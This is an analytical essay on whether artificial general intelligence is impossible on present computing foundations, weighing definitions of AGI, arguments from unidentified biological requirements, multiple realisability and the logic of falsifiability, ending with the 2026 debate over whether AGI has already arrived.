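# Claims that artificial general intelligence is impossible on present foundations, and the appeal to unknown requirements

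## What it means to call general intelligence impossible on present foundations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Today's AI runs on digital computers and relies on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training on data changes the strength of the connections. The best-known kind is the language model, which learns from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Some critics hold that further work on these foundations will never produce general intelligence, because living brains or bodies do something essential that these machines do not.

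The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a claim of this kind in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he starts from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Denning concludes that human-level AI will not emerge from software, because computers work only on encoded information and tacit knowledge resists encoding. "How we host tacit knowledge is largely a mystery," he admits, and he thinks we know only that it is embodied.

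### What counts as AGI

Whether Denning is right depends a good deal on what he means by AGI. As *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, even a flat dismissal of AGI assumes some definition of it, and there are many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

The difficulty of defining artificial general intelligence goes back to the first use of the term. Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology in 1997, used it for systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. His definition covers both what is inside the machine and what the machine can do, and later writers have mostly picked one or the other.

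Some define AGI by performance. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, sets its "Competent AGI" level at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and requires neither a body nor consciousness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It scores systems out of 100, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage.

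*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ enormously and nobody has agreed on the tasks or on the resources a machine may use. This is a fair objection to a vague comparison, but the comparison can be made specific. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) specify a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions. That choice is open to dispute, but people who accept it can at least mean the same thing by "human-level" when they disagree about whether a machine can reach it.

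A second group of definitions concerns how the system thinks. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking by comparable processes. A machine could have either without the other. Their goal is the human-like kind, and one of their conditions is that a system can revise its own knowledge without retraining.

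On the most demanding view, a generally intelligent machine must have a mind. The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Morris and colleagues leave this requirement out of their definition because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

A hypothetical language model does most paid work better than people do. It picks up each new job by writing notes to itself in a file, while its network stays unchanged after training. This model would be AGI under OpenAI's charter, but it would fail the Subasioglus' condition because the knowledge stored in its network never changes. Nobody knows whether it would have a mind in Searle's sense, and another year of excellent work would not settle the question.

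People also disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could be used for such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging AGI", one step above "No AI" on their scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100. The debate over newer models is not much clearer. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that he gave no definition or test.

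Denning's violinist example shows how easily a critic can shift between definitions. He first holds that nobody can pass the skill on to a machine, which is a claim about performance that a robot could refute by playing well enough. He then adds that even a robot that imitated skilled players could not grasp how the musician feels, which no performance could refute. His prediction that language models will never meet the objective of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell human from machine, is ambiguous in the same way. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports a March 2025 study in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This result refutes Denning's prediction if he means passing as human in conversation, but not if he means having human thoughts behind the words.

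Forecasters have less freedom in choosing a definition because they need an event that someone could observe and date, and only the performance definitions supply one. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the version common in expert surveys is a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

### Which foundations

"Present foundations" is just as elastic as "AGI". A critic might mean language models, or every system that learns from data, or every digital computer, or every machine that is not alive. Each of these groups sits more or less inside the next. (Only more or less, because a machine can also learn from data on hardware that is not digital.)

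The nesting matters because impossibility for a broad class of systems carries over to the narrower classes within it, but not the reverse. If no digital computer can be generally intelligent, then no language model running on one can be either. But showing that language models cannot be generally intelligent would not rule out other programs.

In its narrowest form, the claim is that language alone is not enough for general intelligence. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev argue this in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, saying that a general intelligence must also handle gestures, facial expressions and the physical world. They still think machines can achieve AGI, which they define as an ability of "a robot". It is also unclear how many systems the claim still describes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system whole, with its tools and add-on modules,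 because developers seldom release a bare model any more. A limit on what a network can do with text alone may not apply once the same network has a camera, a calculator and a store of notes.

More broadly, "present foundations" can mean learning from data. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) thought that the language models he knew only appeared to reason, remember and make plans. Yet he points out that nobody has shown these abilities to be beyond computation, and that some older programs, which follow hand-written rules and do not learn from examples, already have a few of them. He can therefore be scornful of statistical learning and still consider AGI on a computer an open question.

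Denning cites as evidence Cyc, a project that spent forty years writing common-sense facts into a database and reached 25 million entries without producing an expert. This is a good reason to doubt that people can write out everything they know, but a much weaker reason to doubt systems that learn from examples, since these do not depend on anyone writing the knowledge out as facts. Denning needs a further argument to extend his doubt to those systems.

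Other critics object to digital computation itself. Murat Atilgan's *The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that cognition depends on the electrochemical processes of living nerve tissue, which software cannot supply, however large the model. But Atilgan thinks it could work to reproduce the brain's physical structure and chemistry, including its 86 billion neurons and roughly 600 trillion connections, in a suitable material. An older article in The Conversation likewise calls the computer the wrong route to AGI and asks why nobody has built artificial, inorganic brain tissue. Someone who fully agreed with either piece could still expect AGI one day, though not as a computer program.

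Only the broadest claim, that no non-living machine could have general intelligence, rules out every route of this kind. Denning comes close to it when he says the robot cannot grasp what a musician feels because it lacks a "biological body." This claim also needs the most support, because the critic has to explain what being alive contributes. Denying that brains are machines is not enough, since, as Rapaport notes, even Searle, one of AI's best-known opponents, was happy to call our bodies and brains machines.

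### How strong is "impossible"?

Some things are impossible because the idea of them contains a contradiction. The standard example in computing is the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly in every case, however fast the computer. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts about it, and the prediction would be wrong.

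The psychologist Alison Gopnik comes closest to a claim this strong when she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Her reason is that abilities trade off against each other. The restlessness that helps young children learn fast and flexibly also makes them poor long-term planners. If every possible mind faces such trade-offs, an intelligence that excels at everything is a contradiction in terms. But her observation is not a proof, and it applies to humans as much as to machines, so a machine with a person's uneven mix of abilities would not be a contradiction.

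A perpetual motion machine is impossible in another way. One can describe it without contradiction, but it would break well-established laws of physics. Atilgan puts AGI by software in this class: "The limitation is not computational; it is physical." But he does not name a law that a thinking computer would break, so the comparison with perpetual motion makes his argument look stronger than it is.

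Some tasks are possible in principle but not in practice, such as counting the grains of sand in the Sahara. Practical limits can be real, but they depend on tools and money, which change. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith describe a limit of this kind when they claim that nobody could even begin to gather enough data to train a network for every possible conversation. Rapaport thinks their whole case against AGI is of this "so difficult that it might as well be impossible" kind, although Smith writes in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that AGI "will for mathematical reasons never be achieved".

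The weakest claim is that current methods will not produce AGI. Keith McCormick, a professor of analytics, takes roughly this position in Darden's *AI Is Great at “Normal Science,” but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People* (2026). He thinks AI is excellent at what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is solving puzzles within an accepted framework, but may fall short of AGI without a breakthrough that changes the framework. Even if he is right, that breakthrough could come next year or next century, and it could work on existing chips.

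Critics often argue for a weak claim and then assert a stronger one. Rapaport objects to Landgrebe and Smith's argument on the grounds that "no method can work" follows from "no known method works" only if there are no methods left to find, which is the hard part to establish. He compares them to someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and concludes that nobody can go there.

Strength and layer can also vary separately. Atilgan thinks AGI is physically impossible for software but "not impossible in principle" for an artificial brain, though at least decades away. Summarizing his paper as "AGI is impossible" would leave out most of his view.

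### Requirements, functions and materials

A requirement is a necessary condition, which means the result cannot happen without it. A petrol car needs fuel to run, but fuel alone is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank and a flat battery will not start.

Human brains, in their bodies and societies, produce general intelligence, so all the parts of that system together are sufficient for it. It doesn't follow that any particular part is necessary. A critic who points out that brains have hormones and a metabolism, and computers don't, still has to argue that nothing else could serve the same function before calling them requirements.

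A single counterexample refutes the claim that something is necessary for general intelligence. Johnson reports that Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues at UC San Diego answer the complaint that language models have no bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking's case shows that general intelligence does not require physical dexterity, but it leaves open whether a body is required, since Hawking had one and had grown up able to use it.

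Tests of AGI have the same asymmetry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for an AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues write that a system that fails some of these tasks may not be an AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to make it one.

The other distinction that critics and defenders rely on is between function, which is what a part does, and substrate, which is the material that does it. A kitchen timer's function is to measure time, and its substrate might be falling sand, a coiled spring or a quartz crystal. Philosophers call the ability of different materials to perform the same function multiple realisability, and most optimism about AGI assumes that it holds for intelligence too. The physicist Max Tegmark, in Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017), uses the term "carbon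 chauvinism" for too much attention to the brain.

Atilgan objects that a mathematical simulation of water is not wet. That is plainly true of water, but whether the point extends to intelligence depends on what AGI means. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, and Rapaport thinks cognition is like adding because it consists in handling information, so a good enough copy of it would be the real thing. He has the stronger argument if AGI is defined by performance, since a correct answer is still correct when a computer produces it. If AGI means having a mind, the question stays open, because feeling might turn out to be like wetness, which a simulation does not reproduce.

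Multiple realisability, the view that different materials can support the same mental capacity, does not imply that every material can. People can make knives from steel, flint or ceramic, but not from butter. A critic can therefore accept that materials other than living cells could support intelligence and still deny that digital chips could. But we know that butter fails because it is too soft, whereas a critic who appeals to an unknown requirement has not identified what chips lack.

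## The argument from an unidentified biological requirement

Critics who think that machines lack something essential, but cannot say what, seldom write their reasoning out in full. Let F stand for the unknown functions of the brain or body, and let a "platform" be a machine together with the methods that run on it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The only known general intelligences are living things.
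2. Their intelligence depends on some set of biological functions, F.
3. Present platforms do not implement F.
4. Nobody knows what F is, so nobody can supply it.

Therefore nobody will achieve AGI until a platform implements F.

The physicist Adam Frank writes in *Why organisms are more than machines* that "the only systems that indisputably display intelligence are alive", so if we fail to understand life, "we're probably missing something essential about intelligence". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Beyond Computation* (2002), was puzzled that computer models of living systems were never as robust as the originals. "Maybe we're missing something," he said, "but what could that something be?" Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, calls intelligence "deeply intertwined with the core essence of biology". Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*,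 writes that "until we discover the secret behind general intelligence", AI models can only simulate the behaviour it produces.

It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any of them. Dehghani thinks engineers can build AGI by imitating biology, and Šprogar goes well beyond the bare argument by proposing twelve requirements and a test for each. But the premises are widely repeated, so each is worth testing separately. Premise 2 is about the intelligence of living things, while the conclusion is about every possible intelligence, so the argument works only if F is necessary for both.

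### A sample of one kind

Premise 1 is true on most definitions of AGI, though anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman about GPT-6 Astra will reject it. Even if it is true, we can learn little from it. The only general intelligences we know of are humans and, at a stretch, some other animals, and they have a lot in common. They all consist of cells, run on carbon chemistry, eat, grow up, and descend from the same ancestors. Because these features always occur together, we can't tell which of them intelligence needs by studying living thinkers. For that we would want a case where one was absent.

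Searle (1990) writes in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* that biological systems are "the only systems we know for a fact can think". He then says that we might find other thinking systems in the universe, or learn to make them, and regards the question as "up for grabs".

For most of history, someone could have made the same argument about flight. Everything heavier than air that kept itself up under its own power was a bird, a bat or an insect, and all of them flapped. The essay *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* says that the Wright brothers mainly took a simple model of lift from birds, which they refined in wind tunnels and gliders. They left out the feathers, the flapping, and the meat and bone. Flight turned out not to require being alive, even though every known flier had been.

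The example also partly supports the critics. Aircraft did need lift, as birds do, and a machine without it would have stayed on the ground. But the example undermines the step from "every known case is biological" to "the requirement is biological".

The comparison with flight is also only one example. Daniel Kokotajlo relies on it more than most in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, but even he calls it weak evidence. He would like someone to check how other attempts to copy living things have turned out, in case flight was unusual. Another limitation is that everyone agrees on what counts as flying. The comparison suits AGI defined by performance, because people can watch the machine do the work. It helps much less if AGI means having a mind, because people can't see that a machine has a mind the way they can see a plane take off.

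### What brains use and what intelligence needs

A brain can rely on something that not every intelligence needs. Human thinking, for example, stops within minutes without oxygen, but nobody infers from this that a chess program needs oxygen.

Atilgan concludes too quickly that cognition is inseparable from the body from the fact that hunger affects people's decisions and fatigue degrades their reasoning. Fatigue makes people think worse, so its effect is little reason to count it as a requirement for thinking well. His better point is that general intelligence includes working out which problems matter, and how urgently, when resources are short. A machine may well need to do that, but Atilgan assumes what he needs to show when he calls this ability "intrinsically biological".

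Kokotajlo argues that the brain would look just as complicated and mysterious as it does now even if none of its puzzling features were necessary and AGI were fairly easy to build. He supposes that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for the kind of AI that transforms the world. A brain that large, with that much training, would still not have evolved. It would need ten times the energy and be very hard to give birth to, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances to kill the child. Packing instincts and specialised circuits into a small organ would work better. Much of the brain's intricacy might also serve purposes other than intelligence, such as making us want to reproduce.

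He concludes that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that such AI is hard to build. A stronger case would have to identify a property, argue that AI needs it, and argue that engineers will not find a way to supply it soon. This seems right, and it rebuts many lists of differences between brains and computers, but not a critic who can explain why one of those differences matters.

Whether another material could do the brain's job is the question of multiple realisability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind, and in 1967 he used it to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If an octopus can feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours, then pain cannot simply be a particular state of a human brain.

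The thesis remains in dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that memory is probably multiply realisable and that water is not. Some philosophers reply that all cases of memory may share a physical property. Others doubt that multiple realisation is nearly as common as people have assumed. Polger and Shapiro share this doubt in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, and they want to decide the question by examining the scientific evidence on particular mental states and processes.

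Whether a substitute performs the same function depends largely on how finely the function is described. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij) recounts how Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain and ended up with three different versions. Florence had a soft-paste porcelain by about 1575, the alchemist Johann Böttger made the hard-paste or "true" kind in Saxony in 1708, and Josiah Spode produced bone china, which contains the ash of cattle bones, in 1794. The paper formally describes the task as a search for ingredients and a method that yield a substance with all the relevant properties of the original. All three versions succeed if the relevant properties are whiteness, hardness and translucency, but bone china fails if they also include chemical composition.

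Intelligence is similar in this one respect. Someone who lists only the tasks that people can do will expect many materials to be suitable, and someone who lists everything that happens in a brain will expect very few. (Guest and colleagues would not want the comparison pushed further. They tell the story to warn cognitive scientists against treating the mind as a substance that they can reverse engineer.)

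The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the best recent case on the critics' side in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*. She asks what people could build in practice rather than what is possible in principle. She calls a system's abilities "practically medium independent" if some formal description of the system accounts for everything the system has been observed to do and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She thinks descriptions of the brain fail one condition or the other. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run but leave out most of what brain tissue does, including all its chemical signalling. A description that included every molecule might be complete, but no computer could run it at the scale of a brain.

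Chirimuuta's argument is about energy. Someone signaling with a forearm can send one bit per position if the only code is "up" or "down". If the angle also matters, the same arm can carry far more information, but the code then depends on how that arm moves and is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. Brains had to run on little energy, so she expects evolution to have exploited the peculiarities of living cells in the same way. She cites figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than a hundred thousand times as much.

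This is a serious argument because it gives a reason why the material should matter, but it concerns reproducing what a brain does, and doing so with limited resources. A machine that matches people's performance need not reproduce every capacity of brain tissue, just as an aircraft need not be able to perch. It can also be less efficient, as aircraft fly despite being far less energy-efficient than birds. Chirimuuta could reply that a machine can be too inefficient to build, which is true, but she does not say where that limit is. She also grants that neuroscientists do not yet know how much molecular detail they can leave out, and mentions a drastically simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well. She accordingly limits her conclusion to "human-like" AGI, and allows that new inorganic kinds of computing might achieve it.

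### Knowing that something unknown is missing

The worst problem is with premise 3. To find out whether present platforms implement F, someone would have to compare F with what those platforms do, which is impossible until F has been identified.

Pointing to parts that computers clearly lack, such as hormones, does not solve this problem, because something else in the machine may already do the same job. We can't rule that out until we know what the job is.

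Part of the difficulty is that engineers cannot fully explain what a trained network does, since training sets billions of connection strengths that no programmer chose. The biologist Michael Levin argues in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that our formal models leave things out about both machines and organisms, and that we have to discover by experiment what either can do. If he is right, knowing that a system is a program is not enough to establish what it lacks.

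People sometimes know that something is missing before they know what it is. A baker whose cake fails to rise can be sure that something went wrong. Brooks reasoned this way when he said in an MIT seminar abstract, *Living Machines* (2002), that no artificial system was "ever mistaken for the real thing". In *What is it that makes something alive?*, he takes our failure to build living machines as evidence that we do not understand what life requires. This kind of inference is reasonable, and it rests on something people can observe.

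A machine that falls short might need some biological function, but it might instead need a larger network, better training data or a change to the program. The failure alone is no reason to favor the biological explanation, and the argument would lose its support if a later machine succeeded. Brooks was also describing robots and simulations that did not seem alive, which is a different shortcoming from not being intelligent, because a machine could do every job in an office without seeming alive.

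A critic could also argue from partial knowledge of F. Someone who proved that F involves a process no computer can carry out would know that every program lacks F, even if the rest of F remained unknown. In the same way, someone who knows that a crate is two metres wide can tell that it did not come in through a one-metre door without knowing what is inside. This would be a strong argument, but a different one, because the critic would now have made a definite claim about F and would have to defend it.

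### Building what nobody understands

Premise 4 assumes that if nobody knows what F is, nobody can supply it. This is false as a general rule, because evolution produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding. Although Dehghani insists on biology, he says that evolution did this by trial and error, and he wants engineers to learn from that method.

People also make things they don't understand. Europeans copied porcelain largely by trying out ingredients, including glass, soapstone and animal bones, though spying also helped. *The modern phlogiston*, an article in The Conversation that is critical of computer-based AGI, proposes making AGI out of artificial brain tissue. The plan is to build the tissue first and then find out whether and how it works. The article compares this approach to fire and flight.

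Modern AI uses the same method. Engineers choose a network, a goal and a procedure for adjusting the connections, and leave the rest to training. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. Its programmers gave it no strategy, but it found an unusual one that human players went on to study. The developers of a language model do not program the rules of grammar into it either, yet the trained model produces grammatical sentences. If training can produce abilities that nobody knew how to write down, it might produce F.

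Training might find F, but only if its search includes a way to achieve it. Evolution could change the cells themselves, and if Chirimuuta is right, it used almost every physical property they had. Training a network changes numbers inside a program. Some setting of those numbers may achieve F if F is a kind of information processing that a computer can feasibly do, but a longer training run will not help if F depends on chemistry that no feasible program can reproduce. So this reply to premise 4 assumes that a computer can feasibly achieve F, which the critic denies.

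Biologists also doubt the comparison. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects the idea that evolution programmed the brain. A programmable brain would have elements, such as synaptic strengths, that something could modify "arbitrarily" to reach a goal, and he asks who or what would modify them. An engineer who trains a network has a goal and free access to the connections. These differences make training a poor model of evolution, but they could also make it faster than evolution.

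Whether training produces F also depends on what it rewards. Evolution favoured animals that survived and had offspring, while a language model is rewarded for predicting text. Training does not push a model towards F if the model can predict text perfectly well without it. But if some tasks are impossible without F, training on those tasks will favour any change that brings the model closer to it. A critic who says that F is essential to performance therefore implies that the search has a signal to follow, at least where F can develop in stages.

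Evolution needed an immense number of organisms. Kokotajlo thinks engineers can do better because their searches are more efficient, larger computers make the problem easier, and they can borrow ideas from biology. These are reasons for hope, but they don't establish how long the work will take.

Still, the inference marked by "so" in premise 4 does not follow. Not knowing what F is makes it harder to supply deliberately, but engineers could still supply it without noticing, which is awkward for the critic.

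### Two readings of the requirement

Some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity that Searle took care to avoid. In the abstract of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he writes that anything capable of intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, "must have causal powers equal to those of the brain". He calls this "a trivial consequence" of the fact that brains produce intentionality, since anything else that produces it must also have the power to do so. This doesn't show that it must work the way a brain does, just as an airliner's ability to cross an ocean, which a ship also has, doesn't show that it needs a hull.

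Searle's next claim, which is far from trivial, is that nobody could create a mind just by designing programs. He supports it with a separate argument, the Chinese room. He imagines himself shut in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

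Philosophers have argued about Searle's Chinese room ever since. One well-known reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside does not. Whoever is right, Searle saw that the substantive claim needed its own argument. His argument is about understanding, not performance, since he stipulates that the room's answers are excellent.

F can have either kind of meaning. Suppose it means "whatever general intelligence consists in". Then premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 3 amounts to saying that no present machine is generally intelligent. The conclusion, that nobody will achieve AGI until they build something that has what AGI requires, is trivially true. It would be true even if next year's language model, running on the same chips, turned out to be generally intelligent.

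If F instead means "something biological that computers cannot do", the conclusion becomes important, but premises 2 and 3 now need support. The critic needs evidence that intelligence depends on something of this kind, and the fact that brains are intelligent is not enough.

A critic can easily switch from one meaning of F to the other during a conversation. The critic defends the existence of F by saying that brains must be doing something to produce intelligence, then concludes from F that computers will never produce it. A reader can detect the switch by replacing F with "whatever it takes" throughout the argument and checking whether the conclusion is still worth stating.

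The word "missing" makes it easier to move from a gap in our understanding to a gap in the machine. When Frank writes that we are missing something about intelligence, he is describing a gap in our understanding, which is compatible with a machine that has everything it needs. Brooks, in *The Deep Question*, clearly means the same kind of gap at first. He is looking for a new way of thinking about living things, and his "something that's always in there" involves no new physics or chemistry. He compares it to Alan Turing's account of computation, which he thinks one could have taught to a late nineteenth-century mathematician in two or three days. He admits that this may be wishful thinking. But he also says that we cannot reproduce these biological processes *because* we lack the right explanation, which moves from a gap in the theory to a gap in the machine. That step relies on premise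 4, that people cannot build what they do not understand.

### What ignorance does support

The critic can make a better argument by drawing a weaker conclusion from the same ignorance. Nobody has a full account of how brains produce general intelligence, so nobody can list everything it requires and confirm that computers have it all. We therefore cannot show whether an unidentified function is present in our machines or absent from them. A person who is certain that larger models and more data will lead to AGI is claiming to know something that no one has found out.

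Someone might argue that the appeal to an unknown requirement is more than a debating point only if there is a real candidate for it, and that brain chemistry is one. Brain tissue is full of chemical activity that artificial networks omit, and scientists have not worked out how much of it contributes to thought. Proposing that this activity might matter is quite unlike suggesting that brains might contain an undetectable spirit.

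Kokotajlo's argument limits what the critic can conclude from our ignorance about brains. If the brain would look equally mysterious whether or not computers lacked anything important, then the mystery is not evidence that they lack something. Our ignorance should therefore not make anyone more confident that AGI is out of reach, though it does count against treating the chance of a missing requirement as zero.

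How much doubt remains depends on what AGI means. If it means performance, people can test a machine without understanding either the machine or the brain, just as they could see that an aircraft flew without knowing how birds fly. Each new ability a machine shows is one that did not require the unidentified biological function. If AGI means having a mind, these abilities do not reduce the doubt that the machine lacks something a mind requires.

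## Why such a claim is so hard to confirm or refute

A critic who believes in an unknown function F can watch machines master one ability after another and go on believing in it. Stubbornness may play a part, but so does the logic of the claim, which is easier to see in symbols:

∃F [ ∀x (G(x) → I(x, F)) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → ¬I(y, F)) ]

Here G(x) means that x is generally intelligent, I(x, F) means that x implements F, and P(y) means that y runs on a present platform. The claim is that there is some F that every general intelligence implements and that nothing running on a present platform implements.

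### Claims about "some" and claims about "all"

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that evidence bears on claims about "all" and claims about "some" in opposite ways. No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but a single white one would refute it. One sighting would also prove the claim that a white raven exists somewhere, but no failed search could refute that claim, because the bird might be somewhere else. Popper thought that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, so a bare claim that something exists somewhere did not qualify.

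J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), illustrates the point with a mermaid. If she lives in a region you can search completely, you should expect to find her, but if you can search only a random tenth of it, the chance falls to 0.1. The chance shrinks as the region grows, and if the region has no boundary, you have no reason to expect to find her.

Watkins was more interested in what he called "all-and-some" statements, which combine the two words, such as "Every substance is soluble in some solvent." Dissolving gold does not prove this statement, because there are other substances left to try. Failing to dissolve gold does not refute it, because someone may still find a solvent that works.

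Some statements of this kind are easier to test. "Everybody has a mother" is testable because we know how to look for her. Tracing a person's life back to its beginning could show that it started in a test tube, with no umbilical cord. We have no such way to look for a soul-mate, so a lifetime of searching without success does not count against "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere."

Watkins called the most influential of the untestable statements "haunted-universe doctrines". People who believe that a house is haunted take a rustling noise as support, but a quiet night does not change their minds, since ghosts are often invisible. Determinism, the view that strict laws govern every event, is similar. Each new law of nature seems to confirm it, and believers can attribute any apparently lawless event to our ignorance. Watkins thought these doctrines were true or false rather than meaningless,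 and that they could help scientists by guiding them towards some kinds of theory and away from others. A belief in F could be useful in the same way if it led people to look for F.

The critic claims that there is some function that all general intelligences have and nothing on a present platform has. Because "some" comes before "all", this is the denial of an all-and-some statement, namely that for every function, either some general intelligence lacks it or something on a present platform has it. According to Watkins, the denial of an untestable all-and-some statement is just as untestable. Verifying a statement would falsify its denial, and falsifying it would verify the denial, so if we can do neither for the all-and-some statement, we can do neither for the critic's claim.

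Logical form alone doesn't settle whether such a claim can be refuted. Carl Hempel, whose work Watkins had criticised, replied in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958) that some mixed statements are falsifiable, at least in combination with another hypothesis. For example, "Either every lamp in the house works or some fuse has blown" can be combined with the hypothesis that no fuse has blown, and one dead lamp then refutes the combination. Mongin (1986), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, noted that Watkins's verdict applies only when the things in question are unlimited in number. Stating a limit can make a claim easier to refute. "Every metal has a melting point" is hard to refute, but "Every metal melts below 3,000°C" is refuted by tungsten, which stays solid until about 3,400°C.

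### What would refute the critic

The critic's claim also has a testable consequence. If every general intelligence implements F, and nothing on a present platform does, then nothing on a present platform is generally intelligent. This conclusion doesn't mention F, and it has the same form as "There is no perpetual motion machine." One generally intelligent program on ordinary chips would refute both the conclusion and the critic's claim, even if nobody ever learned what F was supposed to be.

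Results from systems that fall short of general intelligence can't settle the claim. If such a system fails at something, the lack of F is only one possible explanation. If it succeeds, the critic can point out that the claim was about general intelligence, which the system lacks. These results can still make the claim more or less probable, and a likelihood ratio measures by how much.

Confirming the claim is harder still. We would have to examine every possible general intelligence, and we can't examine even one while F has no name. The fact that every thinker we know of is alive doesn't help. Watkins imagines someone visiting the keeper of a swannery to find out whether all swans are white. Asking how many white swans the keeper has seen is not much use. The visitor needs to ask whether the keeper has ever seen one that wasn't white. The eight billion people alive today are like the white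 swans the keeper has seen.

For Popper, a theory earns support by surviving serious attempts to refute it. AI companies are in effect making such an attempt, spending enormous sums trying to build what the critics say is impossible. Each year of failure would therefore support the critics a little, provided that everyone could agree it was a failure.

### Two ways to avoid refutation

Suppose a company releases a program that can do everything an educated adult can do at a desk. The critic can still avoid refutation by describing F so loosely that the program has it, or by defining AGI so strictly that the program doesn't count.

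The idea that intelligence needs a body shows how F can become looser. A program has no body in the ordinary sense, so a generally intelligent program would seem to refute the idea. But Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says one reason people hold it is that a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. This reading is sensible and much easier to defend, but a coding program arguably satisfies it when it runs code, reads the error message and tries again. A critic who adopted this reading only after the machine had succeeded would keep the requirement but give up the claim that computers can't meet it.

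The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, gives a reason for a strict definition of intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could supply a suitable answer to anything a tester typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to believe they do something similar to what we do, not just because they produce the same outputs. He says we can normally recognize real fruit in a grocery at a glance, but not once we know that people have been making convincing fakes.

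The look-up table shows that good answers can come from a process that isn't thinking. But Maudlin also grants that we don't understand how our own brains think. If a machine has to work in a way suitably like ours to be generally intelligent, and nobody knows what our way is, then no performance can establish that a computer is generally intelligent. This definition therefore protects the critic's claim from the only kind of evidence that could have refuted it.

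Either position is honest if the critic holds it from the start. Someone may sincerely use "AGI" to mean a machine that thinks as we do, but then the claim that AGI is impossible implies nothing about how well machines will perform. A critic who defines AGI this way can't tell an accountant that her job is safe because AGI is impossible.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and they want us to judge machines as we judge one another, by conversation and problem-solving. If they are right, current systems are already a counterexample to the impossibility claim, and the missing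 requirement F that the critic proposes does not exist.

The philosophers who discussed the article on Daily Nous mostly didn't treat the matter as settled. Conner suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't do this independently, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to answer questions well. Conner thought this argument far too quick. Daniel Story noticed that the definition of AGI seemed to change partway through the article. Chen and colleagues measure machines against human tasks, but when critics bring up tasks that involve moving a body, they call this an "anthropocentric bias". Defenders as well as critics can therefore change whether a machine qualifies by loosening or tightening the definition.

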